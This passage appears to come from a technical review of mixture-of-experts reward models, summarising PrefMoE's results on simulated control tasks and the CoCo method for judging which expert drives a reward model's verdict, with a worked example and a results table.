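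A blend can still be a better training signal than a single reward. On six simulated walking and running tasks with labels from 100 people, policies trained with PrefMoE scored 84.3 on average, compared with 77.4 for the same network with one expert. On two maze tasks, the averages were 55.0 and 48.6. Going from one expert to two raised scores on the walking and running tasks more than going from two to four. The advantage almost disappeared when only ten people provided the labels, which suggests that extra experts help mainly when people use different standards.

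On five robot-arm tasks, the average success rate rose only from 73.4% to 74.6%, and for opening a door it fell from 80.8% to 74.7%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people agreed on what mattered in the door task, so the router had nothing useful to separate. Their explanation is less convincing for the medium-sized maze. The paper's text says that a single expert did better there, but its results table gives 65.1 for PrefMoE and 60.4 for the single expert.

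PrefMoE was also less affected by wrong labels than the version with one expert. When the experimenters reversed an extra 30% of the labels in the walking and running tasks, PrefMoE kept 88% of its original score, compared with 74% for the one-expert version. The experts may therefore reduce the effect of labelling errors as well as represent different opinions, but how much each contributes cannot be determined from the final scores.

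### What routing weights explain

*Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) shows that routing weights can mislead when read as an explanation of a reward model's verdict. In the reward models it studies, the router receives only the prompt, so its weights show which prompts go to an expert, not how that expert judges the responses. A weight of 0.7 on a "safety" expert therefore need not mean that safety decided the verdict.

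Their method, CoCo, also takes account of the expert's scores. For a prompt x with responses y₁ and y₂, it measures the contribution of expert k as

c_k = g_k(x) |r_k(x, y₁) − r_k(x, y₂)|.

Suppose expert 1 has a weight of 0.7 and scores y₁ 0.1 above y₂, while expert 2 has a weight of 0.3 and scores y₂ 2 above y₁. The weighted differences are 0.07 in favour of y₁ and 0.6 in favour of y₂, so the model prefers y₂. Expert 2 determines the result despite its smaller weight, because expert 1 gives the two responses almost equal scores.

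CoCo describes an expert by using a language model to summarise what the ten pairs with the largest contributions have in common. Wang and colleagues compared selecting examples by contribution with selecting them by only routing weight or only score difference. They used the same reward model for all three methods, with 20 experts trained on preferences from Reddit. The table averages results over selections of the top 1% to 10% of examples for each expert.

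| How the examples were selected | Expert agrees with the full model | Expert is right | Removing the expert changes the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing weight | 77.9% | 64.2% | 8.3% |
| Score difference | 85.6% | 64.9% | 7.5% |
| Contribution (CoCo) | 93.4% | 78.9% | 7.9% |

Among the examples with the highest routing weights, the expert disagreed with the model's final verdict more than a fifth of the time. Examples selected by contribution were much more typical of how the expert affected the model. This comparison favours CoCo somewhat, since training had encouraged distinct contributions in this model. But routing weights did even worse in a model trained to make them distinct, where the expert agreed with the verdict only 57.6% of the time.

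Wang and colleagues caution that a coherent description doesn't prove that an expert represents a real dimension of people's preferences, because nobody knows the true structure of the data. The last column gives another reason for caution, since removing an expert changed the verdict only about 8% of the time, even on that expert's most characteristic examples.
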